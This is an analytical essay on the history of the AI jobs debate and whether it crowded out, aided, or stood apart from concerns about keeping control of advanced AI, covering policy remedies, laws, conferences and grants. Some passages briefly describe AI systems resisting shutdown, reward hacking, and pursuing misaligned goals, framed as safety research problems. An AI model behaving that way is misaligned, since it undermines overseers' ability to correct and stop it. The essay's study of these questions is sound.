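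A tax of $36,000 per replaced worker would make each firm bear the losses it causes, and none would automate. A basic income would raise every firm's sales by the same amount whether or not it automated, so the $11,000 incentive to automate would remain. Retraining and giving workers company shares help partly, because displaced workers then have money to spend. In the model, only the tax fully corrects the incentive. This result depends on firms and customers belonging to the same economy. If only one country taxed automation, its firms could lose sales to foreign firms that automated freely. The model also leaves out the cost of administering the tax.

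*Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) explicitly places its proposal in the tradition of robot taxes. The proposal would add a surcharge when customers buy the use of an AI model, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that models process. This avoids having to define a robot, which would have been a problem for Delvaux's scheme. But tokens used to help a nurse write up notes would be taxed the same as tokens used to replace a clerk, so the tax would be a good way to raise money but only a rough way to discourage layoffs.

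Newer proposals try to change the kinds of AI that companies build and how employers use them. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They favour encouraging such tools through procurement, taxes and investment. Autor, who had answered the pessimists in 2015, now treats the value of human work as something policy can influence through the design of machines.

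Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts the proposals by whether they slow automation, steer employers and workers, buffer people against lost income, or change the role of paid work. For some of these proposals, the table shows which came from the jobs debate and which are older.

| Remedy | Before 2011 | 2015 to 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | American law of 1962 | Almost every government report | Trump administration, Third Way |
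| Wage insurance | Some workers displaced by trade, from 2002 | Obama's budget, Litan | Litan, Anthropic |
| Tax on automation | Little discussion | Delvaux, Gates | *The AI Layoff Trap*, Irwin and colleagues |
| Negative income tax | Friedman, 1962 | Frey preferred it to basic income | Google DeepMind |
| Steering the design of AI | Little discussion | Little discussion | Acemoglu and colleagues |

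*Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, assesses 24 interventions across scenarios from mild disruption to an economy that needs no human labour. It recommends a negative income tax, supported by targeted industrial policy, as the choice governments would regret least. The assessment was automated, using multiple AI agents. Language models are trained on text that includes a decade of argument about automation, so their choice of a remedy that economists have liked since 1962 may partly reflect that literature. A shorter essay of the same title by Jacobs and Imas (2026), for the company's DeepMind Institute, evaluates eleven policies by their effects on welfare and people's agency, their feasibility, and how well they hold up if forecasts prove wrong.

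The main advance since 2016 is that some proposals, including Anthropic's, now depend on how severe the disruption is. For a scenario of 5 percent unemployment, Anthropic proposes training grants, easier occupational licensing, wage insurance, and letting accounts that give citizens a stake in capital hold shares in AI companies. Tying measures to severity is a sensible way to plan under uncertainty, but unemployment is a poor trigger if Imas is right that wages will move first, though Anthropic also advises governments to watch wages, labour force participation and labour's share of national income. Wage insurance has a similar limitation, since it helps people who change jobs but not those who stay while their pay falls.

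Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, reject the whole approach, arguing that such safety nets have failed before and could idle millions of workers. The evidence on Trade Adjustment Assistance is more mixed. An official evaluation in 2012 found that participants earned less than similar workers four years on. Benjamin Hyman later found large gains from retraining that faded over ten years, and Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that the program's wage insurance got people back to work sooner and raised their earnings. Wage insurance pays only people who have taken a job, so the objection about idleness applies to it least.

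Another difficulty is finding anyone to press for these policies. Brookings puts union membership in the American private sector at just under 6 percent, and finds it lowest in the jobs most exposed to AI. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez 2026) proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, partly to rebuild their membership. It notes that union leaders complained about "mechanical brains" some 75 years ago, when a far larger share of American workers belonged to unions.

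### Jobs in laws and international agreements

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 closely regulates AI at work but offers almost nothing to workers whose jobs disappear. It classes software as high-risk if employers use it to choose applicants, decide promotions and dismissals, assign tasks or monitor staff. Employers must inform workers before using such systems, and they may not use AI to infer employees' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. No rule depends on how many jobs AI removes. This focus follows more from AI Now's interest in management than from Frey and Osborne's interest in automation, but the Act's legal basis may explain it better. The Act regulates products and services in a common market, while national governments are mostly responsible for taxes and social security. Its preamble also mentions concerns about controlling AI, in a passage on the risks of the most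 capable models.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used emergency industrial powers to require companies to report on the training and safety testing of the largest models. Its measures for workers were much weaker. It commissioned guidance for employers and two studies, one from the Council of Economic Advisers on AI's labour-market effects and one from the Labor Department on federal support for displaced workers. The council had done the wage calculations in 2016, and its 2024 study again used O*NET, this time to measure jobs' exposure to AI.

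Two days after Biden's order, the British government opened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with an agenda limited to misuse and loss of control at the frontier of AI. The organisers wrote that they did not mean to minimise other harms, among them "the potential for mass automation", but that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle those. This was a less convincing reason to leave out jobs because others were doing little about them. In 2016, by contrast, American officials had set aside superintelligence because it seemed remote.

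The experts whom the summit commissioned took a wider view in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The report lists labour market effects among AI's risks to society, and loss of control among the risks from malfunction. It finds no clear effect on total employment, but early signs of weaker demand for some young workers.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. That July, the administration's AI plan promised retraining and a research hub at the Labor Department. Brookings says the administration's policy on AI and work still centres on skills, and that the subject was "barely on the policy agenda", especially at federal level, until 2026. The second claim understates what Biden had started, but his studies led to no programme for displaced workers, and Congress has passed none.

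State legislatures have gone further, mostly by restricting the use of AI. In 2025, Illinois banned the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals, and other states have introduced similar bills. States with differing politics have followed California's 2024 law requiring human judgement in sensitive decisions such as health insurance claims. Legislators often passed these laws to protect patients and students, and any jobs they save are a side effect. New York lawmakers have proposed taxing companies that replace workers, or denying them subsidies, and New Jersey has bills for a right to retraining. Both ideas are similar to ones Delvaux raised.

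In Congress, a bipartisan bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would make employers disclose layoffs that result from AI. The Council of Economic Advisers acknowledged in 2016 that it might never be able to separate AI's effects from those of other causes, and the bill would leave that judgement to employers. Some employers have a reason to blame AI wrongly, because a company that hired too many people during the pandemic looks better to investors if it attributes its layoffs to AI.

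## The case that the jobs debate crowded out control concerns

By 2018 labour ministries, economic advisers and statisticians had all taken up automation, while almost nobody in government had the job of asking how people would keep control of advanced AI. One explanation is that the jobs debate used up attention that control concerns would otherwise have received. That explanation combines three claims:

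1. Attention is scarce. Officials and journalists can deal with only a few AI issues at a time.
2. Jobs displaced control. Between 2011 and 2017 jobs took the place on agendas and in newspapers that control concerns could have had.
3. The lost time mattered. Earlier attention would have produced research or rules that people can't now produce quickly enough.

If all three are true, the jobs debate left people less prepared for dangerous AI, even if every warning about jobs was sincere and correct.

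Attention is scarce over short periods. An official drafting a report has a deadline, and a president has perhaps an hour for an interview. Over a period as long as 2011 to 2017, attention is less limited because governments can hire staff and newspapers can assign more reporters. The White House workshops of 2016, for example, covered both control and jobs.

It is harder to show that the jobs debate displaced control concerns, because that also requires control to have been next in line for attention. Suppose an official has room for three subjects and ranks five in this order: cybersecurity, driverless cars, jobs, biased software, control. Without the jobs debate, the official would take up biased software instead, and control would still be left out.

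### Who has argued it

It is hard to find anyone who has defended all three claims together. The blogger Scott Alexander comes fairly close in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, where he complains about articles that start from the dangers of AI today and conclude that it can't be dangerous in the future. He was criticizing Daron Acemoglu, the economist who had measured the effects of industrial robots, for writing that people should fear what AI is now and not what it might become. But Alexander was objecting to a bad inference about AI's present dangers in general. Readers who accept that inference dismiss control concerns because they think they have a reason to, not because they have run out of attention for them.

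Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who helped write the 2015 list of research priorities, looks like a more promising source for this argument. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) uses "deflection" to describe how people accept that advanced AI is risky but still argue for doing nothing. Some say that nobody can control research, and he replies that biologists did so in the 1970s, when they halted some recombinant DNA experiments and wrote safety rules for the rest. Some want silence, which he sums up as "Don't mention the risks; it would be bad for funding." Others change the subject, which he calls whataboutery.

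Russell did not include "What about the jobs?" among his examples of whataboutery, though it would fit. His examples are people who answer warnings about AI by asking about its benefits. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, brought up medical errors and car accidents, and Mark Zuckerberg brought up safer cars. Russell discussed job loss alongside surveillance and deepfakes in an earlier chapter, which Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) describes as a tour of the ways AI is already going wrong. He evidently thought job loss was a real problem and not a diversion.

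Two other passages in *Human Compatible* point to explanations other than crowding out. Russell describes a common corporate line that AI threatens neither employment nor humanity, because people and machines will work in teams. Companies that took this line calmed both fears with the same argument, so they had no need to set one against the other. Russell also recalls a visit to Downing Street in 2016, when advisers to the prime minister, David Cameron, feared that the argument over AI was coming to resemble the one over genetically modified crops, which they thought had led to premature and overly strict rules. Officials who fear a public backlash against a technology have a motive to play down alarm about it, even if they have attention to spare.

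Russell attributed his colleagues' resistance to tribalism, the instinct to defend a field that seems to be under attack. An article about him in Air Mail suggests Hollywood may be to blame for how few people listened.

### Jobs, not killer robots

The most quoted version of the argument that jobs were the real issue came from Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who had built AI systems at Google and was then chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. He seems to have first compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars in an interview with Fusion, an American news site later renamed Splinter. Robohub linked to the interview on 27 February 2015. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". In a few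 centuries people might have settled Mars and filled it with pollution, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said he was more worried that machines would displace workers faster than industrialisation had.

He repeated the comparison for years. At a San Francisco conference in March 2016, he said he expected AI to replace jobs within a couple of years and suggested a basic income or paying people to study (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). He said of killer robots, "I don't object to people starting committees to study this," though he did not want to sit on one.

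Ng argued in a talk at Stanford that hype about evil AI was whitewashing the more serious problem of job displacement (Lynch, 2017). At a Harvard Business Review event in July 2017, he said he wished people could focus on displacement "rather than be distracted by these science fiction-ish, dystopian elements" (VentureBeat, 2017). Ng therefore agreed that attention is scarce, but if he was right, fears of evil AI were crowding out the jobs debate rather than the reverse.

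He may have misjudged which worry was more prominent. If so, his talks could be an example of displacement, since a researcher of his standing was telling business audiences which fear to drop. Some journalists took the same side. When Zuckerberg and Elon Musk argued over AI that same month, a writer for Gizmodo Australia called the row silly, partly because true AI was still "a pipe dream", and pointed out that both men stood to gain from automating jobs.

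But Ng's reason for dismissing control concerns had nothing to do with jobs. He saw no realistic path from existing software to human-level AI, and in 2015 he put evil machines hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away. Anyone who believed that would ignore control concerns even in a country with full employment. Ng's later views are a rough test of the crowding-out argument, which implies that people who stop worrying about jobs should pay more attention to control. In a May 2026 letter called *AI Will Not Destroy the Job Market*, he wrote, "There will be no AI jobpocalypse" and called stories of mass unemployment irresponsible. He had dropped the worry about jobs but had not taken up control concerns, though he is only one person.

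### Obama and the singularity

President Obama drew the same contrast more gently in a White House conversation about AI with Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab. Wired, whose November 2016 issue Obama guest-edited, put the conversation online on 12 October, according to MIT News. In a passage quoted by Boing Boing, Obama said most people weren't spending much time worrying about the singularity, the supposed moment when machines surpass human understanding. They were asking, "is my job going to be replaced by a machine?" Fusion headlined its account of the interview, published at Splinter, *President Obama is worried about robots taking your job, not your life*, which is a close summary of the displacement claim.

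Obama was describing the public's worries, though, to bring up a subject he thought the conversation had neglected. He had already talked about general AI. His advisers had given him the impression that it was "a reasonably long way away", and he recommended keeping somebody near the power cord. He was not especially alarmed about employment either. In the part of the answer quoted by Futurism's *Obama*, he called himself optimistic because people had found new jobs after earlier waves of technology.

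His one instruction about priorities was for his national security team to worry more about near-term security threats than about general AI. So among the officials most likely to handle a dangerous machine, control concerns competed for attention with hacking rather than with jobs.

The better evidence for displacement is that the White House gave jobs a report of their own in December 2016 but did no such follow-up on control concerns. Still, officials had set superintelligence aside in October because they thought general AI was at least decades away and that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. Neither reason depended on how urgent the jobs problem was, so officials would probably have reached the same judgement without the jobs debate.

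### What people wrote to the White House

The White House had asked the public for advice that summer and received 161 responses from individuals, academics, non-profit groups and companies (Felten and Lyons, 2016). If concern about jobs was crowding out concern about control, one would expect some respondents to argue for attention to jobs at the expense of control.

In the extracts that MIRI reprinted, the organisations that played down concerns about control gave reasons other than jobs. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, wrote that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence and that successes such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo had given the public a false impression. The Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI blamed "celebrity non-experts" and worried that exaggerated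 hopes and fears would cause a backlash against research. The US Chamber of Commerce argued that fears of rogue AI assume machines can become sentient. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, thought doomsday scenarios belonged in novels and "high-school debate clubs".

MIRI chose these passages because they were about safety and the long term, so they can't show how many respondents cared more about jobs. They do show that when the sceptics discussed superintelligence, they described the danger as remote or imaginary.

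Nate Soares of MIRI worried that a system might pursue its programmed goals "all too well" when those goals did not match what people intended. He rejected the Hollywood picture in which a machine becomes conscious and rebels, so the Chamber of Commerce was refuting a claim that MIRI did not make. More attention might have cleared up the confusion.

Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford proposed four research topics that it considered ready to start:

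- scalable oversight, or keeping a system's behaviour on track when people can check only a little of its work
- interruptibility, or removing a system's incentive to resist when people try to stop it
- reward hacking, or preventing a system from satisfying the letter of its goal in a destructive way
- value learning, or working out what people want from how they behave, even when they behave irrationally

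The two camps overlapped more than their rhetoric suggests. AAAI wanted the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering. It also wanted officials to consider limiting how fast and how widely AI systems make decisions in some settings, so that people could oversee them. Google endorsed the approach of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by its own researchers and others on practical failures, such as a cleaning robot that hides a mess to earn its reward. Control concerns could receive attention when people presented them as engineering problems.

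Members of the public raised both jobs and control when the White House asked for comments on AI. *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the Office of Science and Technology Policy's collection of responses, includes one from a man who asked whether officials had seen *Terminator* and one from a "Concerned Truck Driver" who warned that AI research would automate his job. Of the first fifteen responses, two mentioned lost jobs and at least four mentioned safety, control or hostile machines. Fifteen volunteers aren't a representative sample of the American public, but Obama's remark about what most people worried about doesn't describe them very well.

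MIRI had more reason than any other group to complain about the White House report that followed, yet it called the report "very promising" and its recommendations on general AI reasonable. That reaction is surprising if the jobs debate had crowded out MIRI's concerns. But MIRI may have judged the report generously, since a small institute used to being ignored could be pleased that the White House discussed its subject at all.

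### When lost years would matter

Ng's comparison with Mars also implies that waiting a few years does no harm if the problem is centuries away. Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on his book, that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. When to begin depends on how long preparation takes as well as on when the danger arrives. He added that nobody was moving billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments were already spending heavily to make AI more capable. He thought a closer comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without asking what they would breathe.

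Under the asteroid argument, a delay does harm only if it is longer than the slack, which is the years until dangerous AI arrives minus the years that preparation needs. The survey that the White House cited gave a date of 2040, which was then 24 years away. If preparation takes ten years, the slack is 14 years and a four-year delay does no harm. If preparation takes 22 years, the slack is two years and the same delay means that preparation finishes two years late.

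Russell's own estimate in 2019 was longer, at "say, eighty years", according to the economist Robin Hanson's review, Overcoming Bias' *Russell’s Human Compatible*, although Russell added that superintelligence could come suddenly if it needed only one more breakthrough. If it takes eighty years, four lost years matter only if preparation takes more than 76. AI has since advanced so quickly that eighty years looks far too long, which is the best reason to take the claim about lost time seriously.

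The crowding-out argument also requires that extra attention before 2017 would have led to work that later money could not speed up. Some research can't be hurried, because each result depends on the one before, and training researchers takes years. But if fifty people can do in two years what five would have done in twenty, governments and companies can make up much of the lost time by funding more researchers.

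For this case to hold, the early work must also have been useful for the AI that people later built. Bostrom's topics remain relevant, since researchers still study scalable oversight and reward hacking in language models. It is less clear how much would have come from another of MIRI's proposals, to bring machine learning researchers together with specialists in program verification and the mathematics of formal agents. Language models learn from huge quantities of text, and nobody can yet verify them the way engineers verify a short program.

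Unlike research, regulation can't always wait, because governments may be unable to impose it once an industry has grown rich and powerful. The most serious harm from the jobs debate could be a lost chance to regulate AI companies while they were small. But the debate could have crowded out such rules only if someone was asking for them, and in 2016 MIRI advised the White House against broad regulation.

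## The case that the jobs debate helped control concerns

The jobs debate could also have made control concerns easier to raise. Warnings about lost work gave labour ministries and economic advisers a reason to think about AI, which they had mostly left to engineers. Researchers who feared losing control of AI could seem less eccentric when they appeared beside well-known economists. The economists might also hear arguments about control that nobody made in their own departments.

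The evidence that the jobs debate led ministries to take up control is weak. The White House workshops of 2016 covered jobs and control in one series, and Brynjolfsson (2017), in *AI and the Economy*, counted the workshops among the advances of the previous two years. But the departments that took up jobs did not go on to take up control. The OECD is the closest to an exception, since its principles covered workers from 2019 and shutting down dangerous systems from 2024. By then, though, chatbots had given governments a stronger reason to worry about control than the economists' work of 2013 had.

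### Economists at a safety conference

Economists and safety researchers met in January 2015 at a conference in San Juan held by the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit that Max Tegmark, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and others had started the year before. The programme is in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Brynjolfsson was the only economist on the eleven-member scientific committee, which also included Stuart Russell and the three founders of DeepMind.

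On Saturday afternoon, Andrew McAfee, Michael Osborne and James Manyika of the consultancy McKinsey spoke about how to gain from AI while limiting harm to the labour market. On Sunday, Nick Bostrom, Elon Musk and others spoke in the same three-hour slot about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. Nobody spoke or sat on a panel in both sessions. They may have argued about each other's subjects in the small-group discussions. But the organisers excluded journalists and barred participants from sharing each other's remarks without permission, so there is little public record of who influenced whom.

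Oxford already had researchers working on both job automation and the control of AI. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute belonged to the Oxford Martin School, which had published Frey and Osborne's paper. The Future of Life Institute's conference biographies, *The Future of AI* (2015), list Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, as a research associate of Bostrom's institute. Some of these people would probably have met even without public alarm about jobs.

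The organisers also published an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which more than 8,000 people signed. The prominent signatories include Brynjolfsson, Osborne, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. They also include Oren Etzioni and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, who both thought fears of superintelligence were overblown. They could sign because the letter calls only for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". It doesn't mention superintelligence or unemployment, and economics appears once, in a list of relevant disciplines.

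This breadth made the institute easy to quote. MIRI's extracts show that the Niskanen Center's submission to the White House mocked doomsday scenarios but also quoted the institute approvingly on the need to support safety research.

### The research list and the grants

The detail was in a list of research topics attached to the letter, which became a paper, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Brynjolfsson, Manyika and Osborne all gave feedback on it. The economic part has four topics:

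- forecasting which jobs machines will take, in what order, and what happens to wages
- finding other markets, such as insurance and finance, that AI could disrupt
- comparing remedies, from apprenticeships and tax changes to basic income
- finding better measures of welfare than GDP per person

On remedies, Russell and colleagues noted that some groups, such as ancient aristocrats and many citizens of Qatar today, have not needed to work, and asked what determines whether such people flourish.

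"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" divides its computer science research into verification, validity, security and control. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification, and validity means checking that the specification was the right one. The paper covers each problem twice, first for systems like self-driving cars and then for future systems that outperform people at most mental tasks. Control means a driver taking back the wheel in the first case, and in the second it means shutting down a system that has a reason to resist, because it can't finish its task once it is switched off.

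Economics comes up only in the paper's short-term half, so the paper doesn't connect research on wages to research on control. If anything in it made control look respectable, it was the link to ordinary software engineering, as in the replies to the White House a year later.

Musk gave $10 million for research soon after the conference. CSER (2015), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, announced that most of it would go to technical work and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics. According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the first round awarded about $7 million, part of it from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, to 37 teams out of nearly 300 applicants.

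Two of the grants were plainly about jobs. Michael Webb, a doctoral student at Stanford, received $76,318, and Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, received $69,000. Together they received about 2 percent of the money. Bostrom received $1.5 million for a centre to study AI strategy.

*AI Researcher Michael Webb* (Kumar, 2016) describes the dilemma Webb studied. Technological progress depends on human effort, which taxes discourage, but the more the economy automates, the more tax it may need to support people without work. Suppose a town of 100 people pays $20,000 a year to everyone without a job. If 20 are out of work, the other 80 pay $5,000 each. If 60 are out of work, the other 40 pay $30,000 each, and the engineers among them may decide to work less. Webb wanted to find the path of taxes and subsidies that would serve people best during the change. He treated slower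 progress as a drawback, while someone worried about control might welcome it, so concerns about jobs and control could lead to opposite policies within a single grant programme.

In a proposal to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, Vardi planned a one-day summit on AI and the future of work in Washington, where policymakers could easily attend. He wanted to put the subject on the national agenda more calmly than the press had. In this case a fund for AI safety was paying to publicise the jobs question, so the safety side was helping the jobs debate rather than the other way round.

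A third grant, to Katja Grace of MIRI, addressed both concerns. It funded AI Impacts, a project to forecast when machines will be able to do almost anything a person can. In her summary she wrote that people might then lose control of events, and that this "very likely means they are no longer employable". Forecasting may be the best example of work that serves both concerns, because labour ministries and safety researchers both need to know when such machines will arrive.

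### The economists' own letter

In June 2015 Brynjolfsson, McAfee and fourteen others signed MIT Technology Review's *Open Letter on the Digital Economy*. They called "will robots eat our jobs?" the wrong question because it assumes people can't shape what technology does to work. They asked for changes in areas such as education, infrastructure and immigration, for more research, and for companies to spread opportunity as well as make profits. They mentioned AI once, as a help to doctors, and didn't mention safety or control.

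Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist who signed the letter, recalled in *Inclusive Prosperity* (2015) that the group's discussion started from a "200-year endgame" in which robots do any physical task better than a person. The published letter included little of this long-term view.

Four of the sixteen signatories had been in Puerto Rico five months earlier, and the Future of Life Institute later added the letter to its own collection as *Digital Economy Open Letter* (2016). Bostrom, Russell and Tegmark are not among the sixteen. The letter also made little impression on the public. Fox Business' *Silicon Valley Plan to Reengineer U.S. Economy Is a Major Turn Off*, a hostile article, reported 37 retweets when the publisher Tim O'Reilly sent the letter to nearly two million followers. Retweets and signatures measure different things, but it is not obvious that a separate letter, which thousands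 of people had signed, needed a link to the economists to get noticed.

### Asilomar

The institute held its second conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, the Californian centre where biologists had agreed safety rules for recombinant DNA in 1975. The programme (Conn 2017, *Beneficial AI 2017*) again kept the subjects apart, with McAfee and Jeffrey Sachs discussing the economy on the Friday and Bostrom, Musk and Russell discussing superintelligence on the Saturday. Andrew Ng, who had dismissed control concerns, sat on a panel on workplace automation.

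The table shows who took part in what, according to the names the organisers published. A dash means the name isn't on the published list.

| Person | Puerto Rico, January 2015 | Safety letter, 2015 | Digital economy letter, June 2015 | Asilomar, January 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erik Brynjolfsson | Organiser, speaker | Signed | Signed | Organiser, speaker |
| Andrew McAfee | Speaker | – | Signed | Panellist |
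| James Manyika | Speaker | – | Signed | – |
| Michael Osborne | Speaker | Signed | – | – |
| Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind | Organiser | Signed | Signed | Panellist |
| Nick Bostrom | Speaker | Signed | – | Speaker |
| Stuart Russell | Organiser, speaker | Signed | – | Organiser, speaker |

Only Brynjolfsson and Suleyman are in all four columns. Economists came to safety meetings, but most safety researchers did not sign the economists' letter.

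The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 23 principles that participants at Asilomar agreed on. The fifteenth is that the prosperity AI creates should be "shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity", and the sixteenth is that people should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI. Later principles call for planning against catastrophic or existential risks and for strict controls on systems that improve themselves.

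Each Asilomar principle needed the support of at least 90 percent of participants, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), a rule that favours wording few people object to. Brynjolfsson's slides at the conference listed basic income, wealth taxes and the minimum wage among possible policies. The principles include none of these policies, nor the words "jobs" or "wages".

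Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gave a reason for putting prosperity and safety on one list. He thought people in violent and unequal societies were more likely to misuse AI or handle it irresponsibly, so sharing its benefits would make it safer. This is a good argument about misuse, but it is weaker for AI systems that pursue the wrong goal, since they could do so even in a rich and equal country.

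Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles but complained that the one against assuming upper limits on AI's abilities suggested superhuman AI was close. He called that "a distraction" and said he was "much more worried about job loss" than about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Supporters of the view that the jobs debate helped can point out that the institute kept Weld's signature on a document about existential risk, perhaps because the document also covered what he cared about. But he still told readers of the institute's own website that jobs mattered more.

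California's legislature endorsed all 23 principles without a dissenting vote in August 2018, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). The same legislators seem unlikely to have passed a resolution on self-improving machines alone, so including the other principles probably helped. Kevin Kiley, the assemblyman who led the effort, talked about competitiveness and widespread benefits. The resolution was not binding, which also makes a unanimous vote easier to get.

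### Worries as complements

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, has made the general argument that concerns about AI reinforce one another. In his view, showing people one danger of AI doesn't usually make them less worried about the others, and if anything makes them more worried. He also thinks that measures against one danger mostly help with the others or do no harm. When someone claims that one concern distracts from another, he therefore assumes the claim is false unless it is shown to be true.

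He allows for exceptions. A fixed budget forces a choice between concerns, and a political opponent who hears five warnings may attack the weakest and ignore the other four. Remedies can also conflict, as when breaking up concentrated power makes dangerous systems harder to contain.

Mowshowitz was defending warnings about extinction against the charge that they distract from present harms. The case about jobs needs the reverse claim, that people who worry about work become readier to worry about control, which doesn't follow from his defence. Worry about jobs could plausibly lead to worry about control, because anyone who expects machines to take most jobs already accepts that machines will be very capable, and many sceptics about control reject that. But a person can also conclude that unemployment is the danger and consider no others, as Weld came close to doing.

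### One demand in 2025 and 2026

In its 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, the institute had asked, a few lines apart, whether to automate away all jobs and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* was narrower, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The preamble listed economic obsolescence among the dangers, but neither condition for lifting the ban concerned work.

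In March 2026 a much wider coalition announced the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which treats job loss and the loss of human control as parts of one process. Its preamble describes a "race to replace" people, first as creators and companions and then "in most jobs and decision-making roles", with power passing to unaccountable institutions and their machines. Supporters ranged from Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, to progressives, unions and faith groups, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

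The organisations that signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. PauseAI and ControlAI, which campaign on loss of control, also signed, as did the Economic Security Project, which came out of the basic income revival of 2016. This last group is the most direct link between the old jobs debate and the new coalition. The other groups could have joined because of what AI was doing in 2026 rather than because of the earlier debate.

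Senator Bernie Sanders has also taken up both concerns. In September 2026, eleven months after his committee staff published their estimate of lost jobs, he warned of grave risks to humanity at a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) supports him, but reports that many on the left dismiss such alarm as "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates AI's power and so benefits the companies selling it. Unions are also divided, and many see reasons to back the AI industry, according to Mills Rodrigo's *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (2026).

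### Influence, money and distinctness

The presence of both concerns on the same list doesn't show that one helped the other. AI researchers had discussed control before the jobs debate started. In 2008 and 2009 the AAAI ran a panel on the long-term future of AI, with a subgroup on "Pace, Concerns, and Control". Its members doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen but recommended more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems do. Russell and colleagues described their list as a continuation of that work. The panel's two chairs, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, sat on the Puerto Rico committee. Without the economists, a letter on safety would very likely still have appeared in 2015 or soon after, though perhaps with fewer signatures.

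The safety groups did not need the jobs debate for money either. Tallinn helped pay for the Puerto Rico conference, and he, Musk and Open Philanthropy were among the sponsors of the Asilomar conference. Musk cited computer scientists, and did not mention economists, when he explained his $10 million donation: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Open Philanthropy funded a range of projects, although it thought the field was too young for anyone to be confident about which research directions would work.

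Sharing a platform with concerns about jobs may also have obscured what was distinctive about control concerns. A signature on a letter that doesn't mention superintelligence is little evidence of the signatory's views on it. When Tegmark announced the grants, he played down the popular version of control concerns, saying that the danger of the *Terminator* scenario was that it distracts from real issues.

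The problem is worse in campaign material. Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI*, a 2026 petition from an international campaign group, asks in one list for people to stay in control of decisions and for governments to protect human work. It tells readers that some of the most powerful systems are "explicitly designed to resist being stopped". Safety researchers, by contrast, have warned that a system may resist even if nobody designed it to. Someone who believes the petition would look for an engineer to blame, and might worry less on learning that nobody had designed the system to resist.

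The Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate body of more than 50 organisations that a founder of the Future of Life Institute helped to start, promises AI that is "safe, democratized, and fair". One of its five workstreams covers markets and economic impact, but none is explicitly about loss of control. The 2025 statement, whose only demand was about superintelligence, has about 134,000 signatures, so a campaign on control can attract many supporters without asking for anything on jobs.

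## The case that job loss and loss of control are separate questions

The crowding-out argument and its opposite both assume that worry about jobs changes how much people worry about control. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI thought the two subjects had little to do with each other. In the summer of 2013, shortly before Frey and Osborne's paper came out, Yudkowsky (2013) argued in *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* that AI had not caused the unemployment of the time, and that an AI able to take everybody's job would raise far bigger questions than unemployment. His argument does not rule out crowding out, because separate subjects can still compete for press coverage. But if he was right, people would learn almost nothing about control from even a perfect answer to the question about jobs.

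### Hot dogs and buns

Yudkowsky imagined an economy that makes only hot dogs in buns. A hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so 30 units of labour make ten of each. Then a machine halves the labour needed to make a hot dog. If people still wanted only ten of each, 20 units would be enough and a third of the workforce would be idle. Standard economics predicts instead that five units move from hot dogs to buns, and the same 30 units make 15 of each.

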